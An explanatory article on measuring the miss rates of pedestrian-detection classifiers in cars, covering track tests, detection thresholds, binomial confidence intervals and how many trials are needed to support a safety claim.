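# How many trials a safety-critical classifier needs, and what its miss rate means for a vehicle

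## What a miss-rate test measures

A miss-rate test measures how often a classifier fails to report something that is there. In a modern car, the classifier is a program that uses signals from cameras, and often radar, to decide whether a given thing, such as a pedestrian, a stopped vehicle or a flashing emergency light, is ahead. Automatic emergency braking and self-driving cars depend on that decision. To measure the miss rate, testers present examples known to contain the thing, count the failures and divide by the number of examples. This fraction is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to work out what it implies for real roads, because dangerous failures are rare and any test is tiny compared with a fleet's mileage.

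### One test and its vocabulary

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a track study by the American motoring association, is a useful example. Engineers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy on a robotic platform. The dummy crossed the road at walking pace, timed so that the car would hit it unless the car's systems intervened. Each car made five valid runs in daylight and five after dark, using low beams with no street lighting. The night runs matter because about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

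The crossing is a *scene*, or one distinct test situation. In other tests, a scene may be a photograph, a video clip or a simulated layout. Each run is a *trial*, which presents a scene once and counts as a hit if the classifier reports what it is supposed to detect and a miss if it does not. Further trials on the same scene are *repetitions*. Day and night are *conditions*, factors that testers set on purpose, ideally across many scenes, though AAA used only one.

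A *miss*, or false negative, happens when the thing is present and the classifier does not report it. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a report of a thing that is not there. The *miss rate* is the probability of a miss when the thing is present, and a test estimates it as

miss rate ≈ misses ÷ trials with the thing present.

The Honda Accord neither warned nor braked in two of its five night runs, an observed miss rate of 40% per trial. It had no misses in five daytime runs. Every run included a pedestrian, so the runs don't measure false alarms.

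Even this simple count depends on what the tester scores. AAA recorded warnings, automatic braking and collisions separately, and the three do not agree.

| Failures in five runs, dummy in ordinary clothing | No warning | No automatic braking | Struck the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord, night | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Toyota Camry, night | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu, night | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3, night | 0 | 0 | 1 |
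| Tesla Model 3, day | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The Tesla's daytime miss rate depends on the column. It is 0% for warnings, 100% for automatic braking and 40% for stopping in time. The driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, and regenerative braking stopped the car short in three runs. All three columns measure the whole car, including its brakes and the software that decides when to act, so a run without a warning may result from a classifier miss or from a later part of the system.

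An *encounter* is one whole approach to a thing the vehicle must recognise, usually spanning many camera frames. A *missed encounter* is one in which the vehicle does not recognise the thing in time to respond safely. The Malibu's results show why the definition includes timing. At night it warned in four runs out of five and still struck the dummy in four. Its warnings came 9 to 15 metres from the dummy, compared with 17 to 20 metres by day. Miss rates per frame, per trial and per encounter are different measures, so a reported miss rate should state which one it is.

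### Why accuracy is the wrong summary

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most familiar score for a classifier, but it works badly when what the classifier is meant to detect is rare. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports one | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Classifier reports none | 40 | 9,880 | 9,920 |
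| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right on 9,940 of 10,000 images, an accuracy of 99.4%, but it misses 40 of every 100 pedestrians. A program that always answered "no pedestrian" would be 99.0% accurate.

At least one real model behaves much like that program. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models small enough to run in a car. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. When asked whether any pedestrians were crossing the road in simulated scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost always answered "No". It scored 17.3% and made no false alarms on the 180 empty scenes. On a test set where 99% of the images were empty, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 99%. Yet it beat the other eight models at counting the pedestrians in a scene.

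### The threshold

Most pedestrian classifiers are detectors, which draw a box around each suspected pedestrian and give it a confidence score. The software discards every box that scores below a set threshold and reports the rest. Suppose four real pedestrians score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, a litter bin scores 0.3 and a signpost 0.15. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector misses two pedestrians and raises no false alarms. At 0.25, it misses one and reports the bin. At 0.1, it misses nobody and reports both the bin and the signpost. A tester can get a miss rate of zero from the same detector by setting the threshold low enough, so a miss rate means little unless the tester also gives the threshold and the false-alarm rate at that threshold.

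*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) measures how many false detections 44 detectors from 2022 produce when they are set to miss as few nearby pedestrians as possible. The test images included 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. With each detector's threshold chosen to minimise misses among those 348, no detector missed more than one. But at these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest "ghosts", meaning reports unrelated to any real pedestrian, produced 0.48 per image. If a camera delivered ten images a second and ghosts appeared at the same rate, there would be nearly five a second before any filtering over time, too many for a car to brake for them all.

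Researchers often average the miss rate over several thresholds instead of choosing one. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports a log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels between 0.01 and 1 per image. It rose from 14% by day to 20% at night for one detector trained on daytime images, and from 15% to 19% for another. This average is a fair way to rank detectors, but a vehicle runs at one threshold, and its miss rate there may be well above or below the average.

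A vision-language model that answers yes or no may have no threshold to set, but rewording the question can have a similar effect to moving a threshold, so the exact question is part of the classifier under test. When Theodoridis and colleagues replaced "Are there any people in the image?" with "Do you see any humans present in the image?", one model's false-alarm rate on 200 images labelled as empty rose from 4.5% to 47.5%.

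### Three kinds of pair

Testers often want to know whether a classifier does worse at night than by day, or whether new software is better than the old. A *pair* is two trials matched on everything except one factor. Pairing helps because scenes differ greatly in difficulty, and matching keeps that difficulty the same for both trials.

AAA repeated its crossing test with the dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. At night, the Accord braked in none of its runs, though it had braked in three of five when the dummy wore ordinary clothing. The Malibu avoided the dummy in three runs, up from one with ordinary clothing. Carrier Management (2025) reported tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that varied both clothing and street lighting. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 struck the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, and neither slowed when the dummy wore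 reflective strips on its limbs. These percentages pool runs from different conditions, so they depend on the mix of conditions the testers chose.

The day and night images used by George and colleagues show different streets and different people, so the rise from 14% by day to 20% at night combines the effect of darkness with the effects of any other differences between the two sets.

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested three older general-purpose models on the same 1,000 daytime street images. LLaVA overlooked 2,862 objects and invented 1,418. GPT-4o overlooked 2,123 and invented 154, while GPT-4.5 overlooked 1,591 and invented 252. Because the images were identical, the differences can't come from one model getting easier images. GPT-4.5 overlooked fewer objects than GPT-4o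 but invented more, which is the threshold trade-off again, and neither count alone is enough to determine which model is safer.

Matched scenes differ only in whether the object to be detected is present. For example, the tester shows the classifier the same zebra crossing twice, once with a pedestrian and once empty, which is easy to do in a simulator. Only a classifier that responds to the pedestrian gets both scenes right. One that has learned to answer "yes" at every zebra crossing gets the empty scene wrong, and one that always answers "no" misses the pedestrian.

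### Where variation between trials comes from

An ordinary classifier with fixed software is deterministic, so it gives the same answer to the same image every time. Showing it one photograph a hundred times produces a hundred hits or a hundred misses, and the last ninety-nine trials add no information. Yet in one night scene the Accord braked in some runs and not in others, so something must have differed between the runs.

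On a track, the input differs from run to run. AAA accepted any run in which the car held its speed to within 1.6 km/h and its lane position to within 0.3 metres, with similar limits on the dummy. Even within those limits, the camera never records exactly the same picture twice, and sensor noise adds further differences, particularly in the dark. These differences matter more when the classifier is close to its threshold. By day, the Accord began braking between 11.2 and 11.7 metres from the dummy in all five runs. At night, under the same tolerances, it began braking at 5.9, 8.9 and 9.9 metres in three runs and didn't brake in the other two. The dummy was probably easy to detect by day and borderline at night, when small differences in the input were enough to change the result.

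Generative models, including vision-language models, add randomness of their own. They normally pick each word of an answer by a weighted random draw, so the same image and question can yield "yes" once and "no" the next time. Testers can switch the draw off and always take the most likely word, as Theodoridis and colleagues did, but the output may still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes one reason. A shared server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the numerical result for this one. When two words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks.

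Miss rates often differ most between scenes. George and colleagues tested detectors trained on daytime data. In daytime scenes, one had a log-average miss rate of 4% on a standard subset of reasonably visible pedestrians and 24% on partly hidden ones.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources for tests of language models, and the same split works for misses. Write *p*ₛ for the probability that the classifier misses in scene *s*, and *p* for the average of *p*ₛ over all scenes. The variance of a single trial's outcome, scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, is then

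*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ₛ between scenes + average of *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) within scenes.

Suppose two hypothetical classifiers both miss 10% of the time. One always misses in a tenth of scenes and never in the rest, while the other misses one time in ten in every scene. Both have a total variance of 0.09, but it lies entirely between scenes for the first and entirely within scenes for the second. Repeating trials in the same scenes can average out the within-scene variance but does not reduce the between-scene variance. Wang notes that conventional classifiers have little within-scene variation.

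### What confidence means

A miss-rate test estimates the true miss rate, which is the rate that an endless series of trials of the same kind would give. Whether the test has five runs or five hundred, the measured rate can be above or below the true rate by chance. A *confidence interval* is a range of miss rates calculated from the data by a fixed method. If many teams independently ran the whole test and each calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains it or does not, and the team that calculated it cannot tell which.

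The lower end of the range hardly matters for safety, so testers often quote only an *upper confidence bound*, the largest miss rate still compatible with the data at the stated confidence level. Suppose a classifier has no misses in 100 independent trials. If its true miss rate were 10%, this result would occur in about one in 38,000 such tests, so 10% is not credible. If the true rate were 1%, it would occur in 37% of tests, so testers cannot rule out 1%. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a test with no misses would have a 5% chance of occurring, which is just under 3% here. For the Camry's five night runs without a miss, treated as independent, the upper bound is about 45%.

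Confidence in this sense covers only random sampling error. It does not account for wrong labels or for conditions the test left out, such as rain. Human volunteers reported people 13% of the time on real street images that Theodoridis and colleagues had labelled as empty. These reports counted as errors, but most likely distant pedestrians were visible and nobody had marked them.

Judging a classifier takes more information than "no misses in 100 trials". The result's meaning depends on whether the trials were 100 different scenes or ten scenes shown ten times each, how many were at night, and whether each was a single frame or a whole approach. It also depends on the classifier's threshold, how many false alarms it raised at that threshold, and whether it recognised pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. A competitor with one miss in 100 may be worse or may just have been unlucky.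 Even if the true miss rate is 1%, working out how often a car will miss a pedestrian requires knowing how often it meets one it has to recognise.

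## Confidence intervals for a miss rate

Several statistical methods can turn a count of misses into a range of plausible miss rates. They give similar ranges when misses are common, but when misses are rare, as they should be in a safety test, the ranges can differ a lot and the best-known method becomes unreliable.

All of them start from the same model. A test has *n* independent trials with the thing present, the classifier misses *x* of them, and the true miss rate is *p*. The scenes may differ in difficulty, as long as testers draw each one at random from the same population. Repetitions of one scene are not independent, so the formulas don't apply to them without correction. The probability of exactly *x* misses follows the binomial distribution:

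P(*x* misses) = C(*n*, *x*) × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* of the *n* trials are the misses.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks takes the measured rate p̂ = *x*/*n* and adds a margin on each side:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The central limit theorem justifies using that curve, because the average of *n* independent results follows it closely once *n* is large enough. Statisticians call this interval the Wald interval.

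For 3 misses in 100 trials, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, although a miss rate can't be negative. For no misses in 100, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although 100 trials can't prove that the classifier never misses. The margin depends on p̂, so a test that has too few misses by chance both lowers and narrows the interval.

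Statisticians usually judge an interval method by its *coverage*, the share of tests in which the interval contains the true rate. If the true miss rate is 1%, 37% of 100-trial tests have no misses. Those tests all give an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so the coverage is 63% instead of 95%.

Coverage does not improve steadily with more trials. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one miss, where the upper end of the interval is about 2.96/*n*. That is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so the intervals from these tests, which make up 15% of the total, all stop containing the true rate.

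The common textbook rule for using the Wald interval, that the expected numbers of misses and hits both be at least 5 or at least 10, is not strict enough. Testers also can't check it, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true rate. Brown and colleagues showed that with *np*(1 − *p*) as high as 10, coverage can still fall to about 92.6% however large *n* becomes, and with 5 it can fall to 87.5%. They concluded that nobody should use the interval. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) examined it for tests of 20 items and found an average coverage of 85.1%. Coverage dropped almost to zero when recall, which is one minus the miss rate, was near 0 or 1, and a good classifier's recall is near 1.

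### Three better intervals

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, calculated intervals directly from the binomial distribution. The upper end of their 95% interval is the miss rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few misses as were observed, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many or more. For 3 misses in 100 trials, the interval is 0.6% to 8.5%.

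The ends can be written with the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. If B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point with a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) curve to its left, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, then

lower end = B(α/2; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1), upper end = B(1 − α/2; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*).

Spreadsheets have a function for B. The lower end is 0 when there are no misses. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. The coverage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

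Brown and colleagues trace a second method to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. It keeps the normal curve but changes the standard error. For each candidate rate *p*, it uses √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error the test would have if *p* were the true rate, and keeps every *p* that lies within *z* of these standard errors of p̂. Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

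(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + *z*²/(4*n*)).

The interval's centre is close to (*x* + 2)/(*n* + 4), as if the tester had added two misses and two hits to the results. This keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point when there are no misses. With no misses in 100 trials, it runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, meaning that it begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the miss rate before the test. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½). After *x* misses in *n* trials, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½), and the interval takes its middle 95%:

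lower end = B(α/2; *x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½), upper end = B(1 − α/2; *x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½).

Brown and colleagues set the lower end of the Jeffreys interval to zero when there are no misses. Otherwise, the interval for 0 in 100 would start at about 0.0005% and exclude any lower miss rate. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) criticises Bayesian intervals for this kind of defect, because their coverage is zero at some values of *n* and *p*. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the exact interval. Its upper end is the exact interval's upper end for half a miss fewer, and its lower end is the exact interval's lower end for half a miss more.

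Direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives the coverage of each nominal 95% interval in a test of 100 trials.

| True miss rate | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 3% | 80.2% | 96.9% | 92.1% | 98.9% |

Coverage counts intervals that lie too high and too low equally, but an interval that lies too low is more dangerous because it makes the classifier look safer than it is. At a true rate of 0.1%, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals exclude the true rate only in tests that include a miss. They then lie entirely above 0.1%, so the tester believes the classifier is worse than it is, which is harmless for safety. The lowest coverage that Brown and colleagues report for the Wilson interval, 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.18/*n*, is also caused by intervals that lie too high.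 At a true rate of 3%, more than half of the Jeffreys intervals that exclude the true rate lie too low. They come from the roughly 4.8% of tests that have no misses, where the interval's upper end is 2.5%.

For general use, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval when *n* is 40 or less. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never fall below the stated level. There is good reason to require this in a safety case. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* also recommends the Wilson interval in most practical cases and the Clopper-Pearson interval when being conservative is essential. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason.

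### No misses at all

The exact upper bound has a simple formula when the classifier misses nothing. If the true miss rate is *p*, one trial is a hit with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials are all hits with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to α, the risk of error the tester accepts, gives the upper bound:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = α, so *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

For 95% confidence and 100 trials, that is 1 − 0.05^(0.01), or 2.95%.

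Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6.

The shortcut always gives a higher bound than the exact formula, so it errs on the safe side. The gap is large only in very small tests. For five trials the shortcut gives 60% instead of 45%, but for 30 trials it gives 10% instead of 9.5%. Testers can also solve the rule for *n* to choose the number of trials before a test.

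The next table compares the methods on three results. The ranges are two-sided 95% intervals, and the last column is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson | One-sided exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.70% | 0% to 2.47% | 0% to 3.62% | 2.95% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.25% | 0% to 0.37% | 0.30% |
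| 3 in 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.9% to 7.8% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 7.6% |

Ten times as many trials without a miss lower the bound by a factor of ten. With 100 trials, the lowest bound this method can give is 2.95%, however good the classifier is. A flawless classifier and one that misses once in 1,000 will usually both have no misses in 100 trials, so they will get the same bound.

Three misses in 100 trials are compatible with a true miss rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, a fourteenfold range. This interval overlaps the one for no misses in 100, so a classifier with three misses is not clearly worse than one with none. Overlap is only a rough guide, though, and a proper comparison needs an interval for the difference between the two rates.

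### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A safety claim of the form "the miss rate is below 1%" is wrong only if the true rate is higher, so testers can put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end of the interval. A two-sided interval splits the risk equally between both ends. Scholz, a statistician at the University of Washington, explains that combining a lower and an upper bound, each with a 2.5% risk, gives an interval with a total risk of at most 5%.

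This is why a test with no misses has two different "95%" limits. For 0 misses in 100 trials, the one-sided bound is 2.95%, the solution of (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is 3.62%, the solution of (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.025, and is also the 97.5% one-sided bound. The two-sided version of the rule of three is therefore about 3.7/*n*. If a report gives only "95% confidence", the reader can't tell which limit was used.

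The coverage guarantee depends on choosing the method before seeing the result. Suppose a team plans a two-sided exact 95% interval but switches to the one-sided bound whenever it sees no misses, because the lower end is then zero and can't be wrong, so reserving 2.5% for it seems wasteful. At a true miss rate of 3%, switching lowers the coverage of the team's 100-trial tests from 98.9% to 94.2%, below the advertised 95%.

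One-sided bounds are also easier to combine into an argument about a whole vehicle. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) analyse a simplified car that must brake for stationary obstacles. To show fewer than one collision per 100,000 km, they need to show that the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Each step needs only an upper bound. They use exact one-sided bounds and warn that any approximate bounds used instead must be conservative.

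A good two-sided interval can give a poor one-sided bound. The interval may be too short at one end and too long at the other, and these errors partly cancel in its overall coverage. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the Wilson method looks better in the usual two-sided plots than in one-sided ones.

Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, calculated the one-sided coverage of ten methods for samples of 30. They plotted lower bounds for proportions near one, which by symmetry behave like upper bounds for miss rates near zero. The Clopper-Pearson bound's coverage never fell below 95%. It was 100% for miss rates up to 9.5%, because the upper bound from 30 trials is never lower than that, even with zero misses. The Jeffreys bound's coverage dipped sharply for proportions near zero or one.

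In 2005 T. Tony Cai, who co-wrote the 2001 review, published a one-sided bound that corrects for the skew of the binomial distribution when *p* is near 0 or 1. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* reports that he recommended it for general use. Liu and Kott also rank it among the best because its coverage stays close to 95% for almost all values of *p*, although it dips to 88% at one point near one end of the range.

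The dip matters for safety testing because it affects tests that end without a miss. After 100 trials with no misses, Cai's formula gives a 95% upper bound of 2.0% and the Jeffreys method gives 1.9%, compared with 2.95% from the exact method. If the true miss rate is 2.1%, about 12% of such tests will have no misses, and the Cai and Jeffreys bounds will then both be below the true rate. The tester therefore runs a risk of about 12% instead of the intended 5%. The exact method requires more trials to support the same claim, but it keeps this risk at or below 5%.

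### What a Bayesian interval adds and assumes

Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian interval gives the probability that this particular classifier's miss rate is below the bound, because it treats the unknown miss rate as having a probability distribution. After no misses in 100 trials, a tester who accepts the Jeffreys prior can say there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1.9%. The tester can also use the posterior distribution directly in later calculations, such as the expected number of misses per year, and carry its uncertainty through to the result.

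The drawback of a Bayesian interval is that it depends on the prior, most of all when the test has few misses or none. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all miss rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it puts 1% of its probability on rates below 1%. The Jeffreys prior puts 6.4% there. After 100 trials without a miss, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 2.9% and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%, even though people describe both as uninformative.

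An informative prior can have a much larger effect. Suppose a manufacturer's previous software performed well and the team adopts the prior Beta(1, 999), which has an average miss rate of 0.1%. The 95% bound is 0.30% before any trials of the new software and 0.27% after 100 trials without a miss. This prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 998 trials without a miss. It may be reasonable if the team has that much evidence and the evidence still applies to the new version. If the update changed how the classifier behaves at night, most of the evidence behind the bound comes from a classifier that behaved differently.

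### The case against the normal curve in AI evaluations

The Wald interval remains popular in AI research. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) list several recent papers that use or recommend it for tests of language models, including the report on Meta's Llama 3. They argue that researchers should not rely on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many specialised tests are that small. On one real test of 20 questions about using software tools, the Wald intervals for some models extended below 0% or above 100%, or had zero width.

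The paper's main evidence is a simulation in which the true accuracy is known. Each of its five runs drew 100 accuracies evenly from 0% to 100% and, for each accuracy, simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests per run. Nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling a test's own results, also did badly. It can't help with a test that has no misses, because every resample has no misses either. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to 95% even in small tests. The paper recommends those two and describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as too wide.

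Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but point out that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a given test is large enough. The alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large tests. In response to the objection that Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, they simulated groups of models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the Wald interval.

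For a safety-critical classifier, the simulation understates the problem. Only about 5% of the simulated models had an error rate below 5%, so the average of 92.5% mostly describes models that fail often. At a true miss rate of 1%, coverage with 100 trials is 63%. The threshold of "a few hundred" trials is also too low for rare misses. Brown and colleagues found coverage of only 85.2% at 954 trials when the true rate was 0.5%. The expected number of misses matters more than the number of trials. If a classifier misses once in 1,000 trials on average, a test of 1,000 trials still has a 37% chance of producing no misses, in which case the Wald interval will again run from 0% to 0%.

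## How many independent trials are enough

The number of trials needed depends on the miss rate the tester wants to claim. A tester needs about 300 trials without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to claim one below 0.01%.

A limit on the miss rate and a confidence level define the claim. The test plan also has to account for how likely a classifier that meets the limit is to pass. Otherwise, testers can run thousands of trials in a test that a good classifier will probably fail. The calculations below again assume that the trials are independent and that the classifier's threshold is fixed before the test begins.

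### Plans that allow no misses

In the simplest plan, the tester runs *n* trials and accepts the claim only if the classifier misses nothing. The number of trials comes from solving the zero-miss formula, (1 − *p*)^*n* = α, for *n*. Here *p* is the limit in the claim and α is the accepted risk of passing a classifier that doesn't meet it:

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, that is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, which the tester rounds up to 299.

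| Claim: miss rate below | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, so the choice of miss-rate limit affects the number of trials much more. If a track run takes ten minutes (an invented figure), 29 runs take about five hours and 29,956 take nearly 5,000 hours. Claims of a miss rate below about 1% therefore usually have to rely on recorded images or simulation, and the tester also has to show that those scenes represent real roads.

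### Plans that allow some misses

A zero-miss plan fails a classifier for a single miss, however many trials it gets right. A plan can allow up to *c* misses if it includes more trials to make up for them. The tester looks for the smallest *n* at which a classifier exactly at the limit would have *c* misses or fewer with probability at most α. For one allowed miss, the condition is

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ α.

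The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the smallest *n* that works is 473. With two allowed misses it is 628, with three 773, and with five 1,049. All these plans support the same claim, so one miss in 473 trials is as good evidence for a miss rate below 1% as none in 299, even though the measured rates are 0.2% and zero.

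Sometimes the tester wants to know the miss rate itself, perhaps to use it in a later calculation, and has no limit to prove. The tester can then choose *n* to give an interval of a certain width. If the expected rate is *p* and the 95% interval should extend about *w* on each side, a first estimate is

*n* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*².

It takes about 384 trials to measure an expected rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, and about 1,520 to measure an expected rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials.

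This formula relies on the normal curve, so it needs checking when misses are rare. If the 1,520 trials produce the expected 15 misses, the exact interval runs from 0.6% to 1.6%, extending further above the measured rate than below it. Planning by the number of misses is often easier when they are rare. Measuring a miss rate to within a fifth of its own value takes about 96 misses, or roughly 9,600 trials if the rate is 1% and 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

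### The chance that a good classifier passes

Suppose a classifier is claimed to have a miss rate below 0.1%, and its true miss rate is 0.05%. The claim is true, but the probability that the classifier passes the 2,995-trial zero-miss test is only 0.9995^2,995, or about 22%. This probability is the test's *power*, the chance that a test supports a claim when the claim is true.

One miss in 2,995 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.16% on the miss rate. The tester then can't claim that the rate is below 0.1%, but has no good evidence that it is above 0.1% either. To have an 80% chance of passing a zero-miss test, a classifier needs a true miss rate about 13 times lower than the limit being tested.

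Allowing misses raises the power. The next table shows the chance of passing four plans, all of which support "below 1%" at 95% confidence.

| Plan | True miss rate 0.1% | True miss rate 0.25% | True miss rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no misses | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 473 trials, at most 1 | 92% | 67% | 32% |
| 628 trials, at most 2 | 97% | 79% | 39% |
| 1,049 trials, at most 5 | 99.9% | 95% | 57% |

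To choose a plan, the tester guesses the true miss rate from earlier data, then raises the number of allowed misses until the power is high enough, usually 80% or more. For a 0.1% limit and a true rate of 0.05%, allowing eleven misses requires about 18,200 trials and gives a power of 79%. Allowing twelve requires 19,439 trials and gives a power of 82%.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the same figure in their sample-size table. The table lists how many trials the perception system needs to have at least an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below 0.1%, if the true rate is 0.05%. Their simplified car "misses" when a single distance estimate is so far above the true distance that the car doesn't brake.

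| Confidence | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 92% | 15,922 |
| 95% | 19,439 |
| 98% | 26,493 |
| 99% | 31,839 |
| 99.5% | 35,939 |

At 95% confidence, this is more than six times the 2,995 trials of the zero-miss plan. Either number can support a 0.1% claim. The smaller one is enough if the classifier happens to have no misses in the trials, while the larger one gives a classifier whose miss rate is half the limit a good chance of passing.

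The table includes unusual confidence levels such as 92% because the team can divide the total risk of error between the two parts of its safety argument, the perception failures and the obstacles on the road. In one example, the target is fewer than one collision per million kilometres at 90% confidence, with limits of one failure in 1,000 obstacles and one obstacle per 1,000 km. The assumed true rates are again half the limits. If each part gets a 5% risk, the team needs 19,439 perception trials and about 19,443 km of road observations. If the perception part gets 8% and the road part 2%, it needs 15,922 trials and about 26,498 km, which is better when trials are expensive and road data is cheap. Both splits add up to 10%, but if the two data sets are independent, the combined risk is slightly lower, 9.75% for the even split.

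These numbers depend heavily on the assumed true miss rate. A classifier ten times better than the 0.1% limit has a 92% chance of passing a test of about 4,740 trials with one miss allowed. A classifier only 10% better than the limit, with a true miss rate of 0.09%, needs roughly 600,000 trials for an 80% chance of passing. Improving a borderline classifier often costs less than running enough trials to prove that it meets the limit.

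### Trying again and stopping early

The stated confidence applies to the whole procedure that led to a pass. Consider a classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1%, which passes the 299-trial zero-miss test 5% of the time. If the team reruns the test with fresh scenes after each failure and reports only the successful run, the chance of a pass rises to 9.7% with two attempts, 22% with five and more than 50% with fourteen. Even if the final report accurately describes 299 trials without a miss, the result no longer supports 95% confidence.

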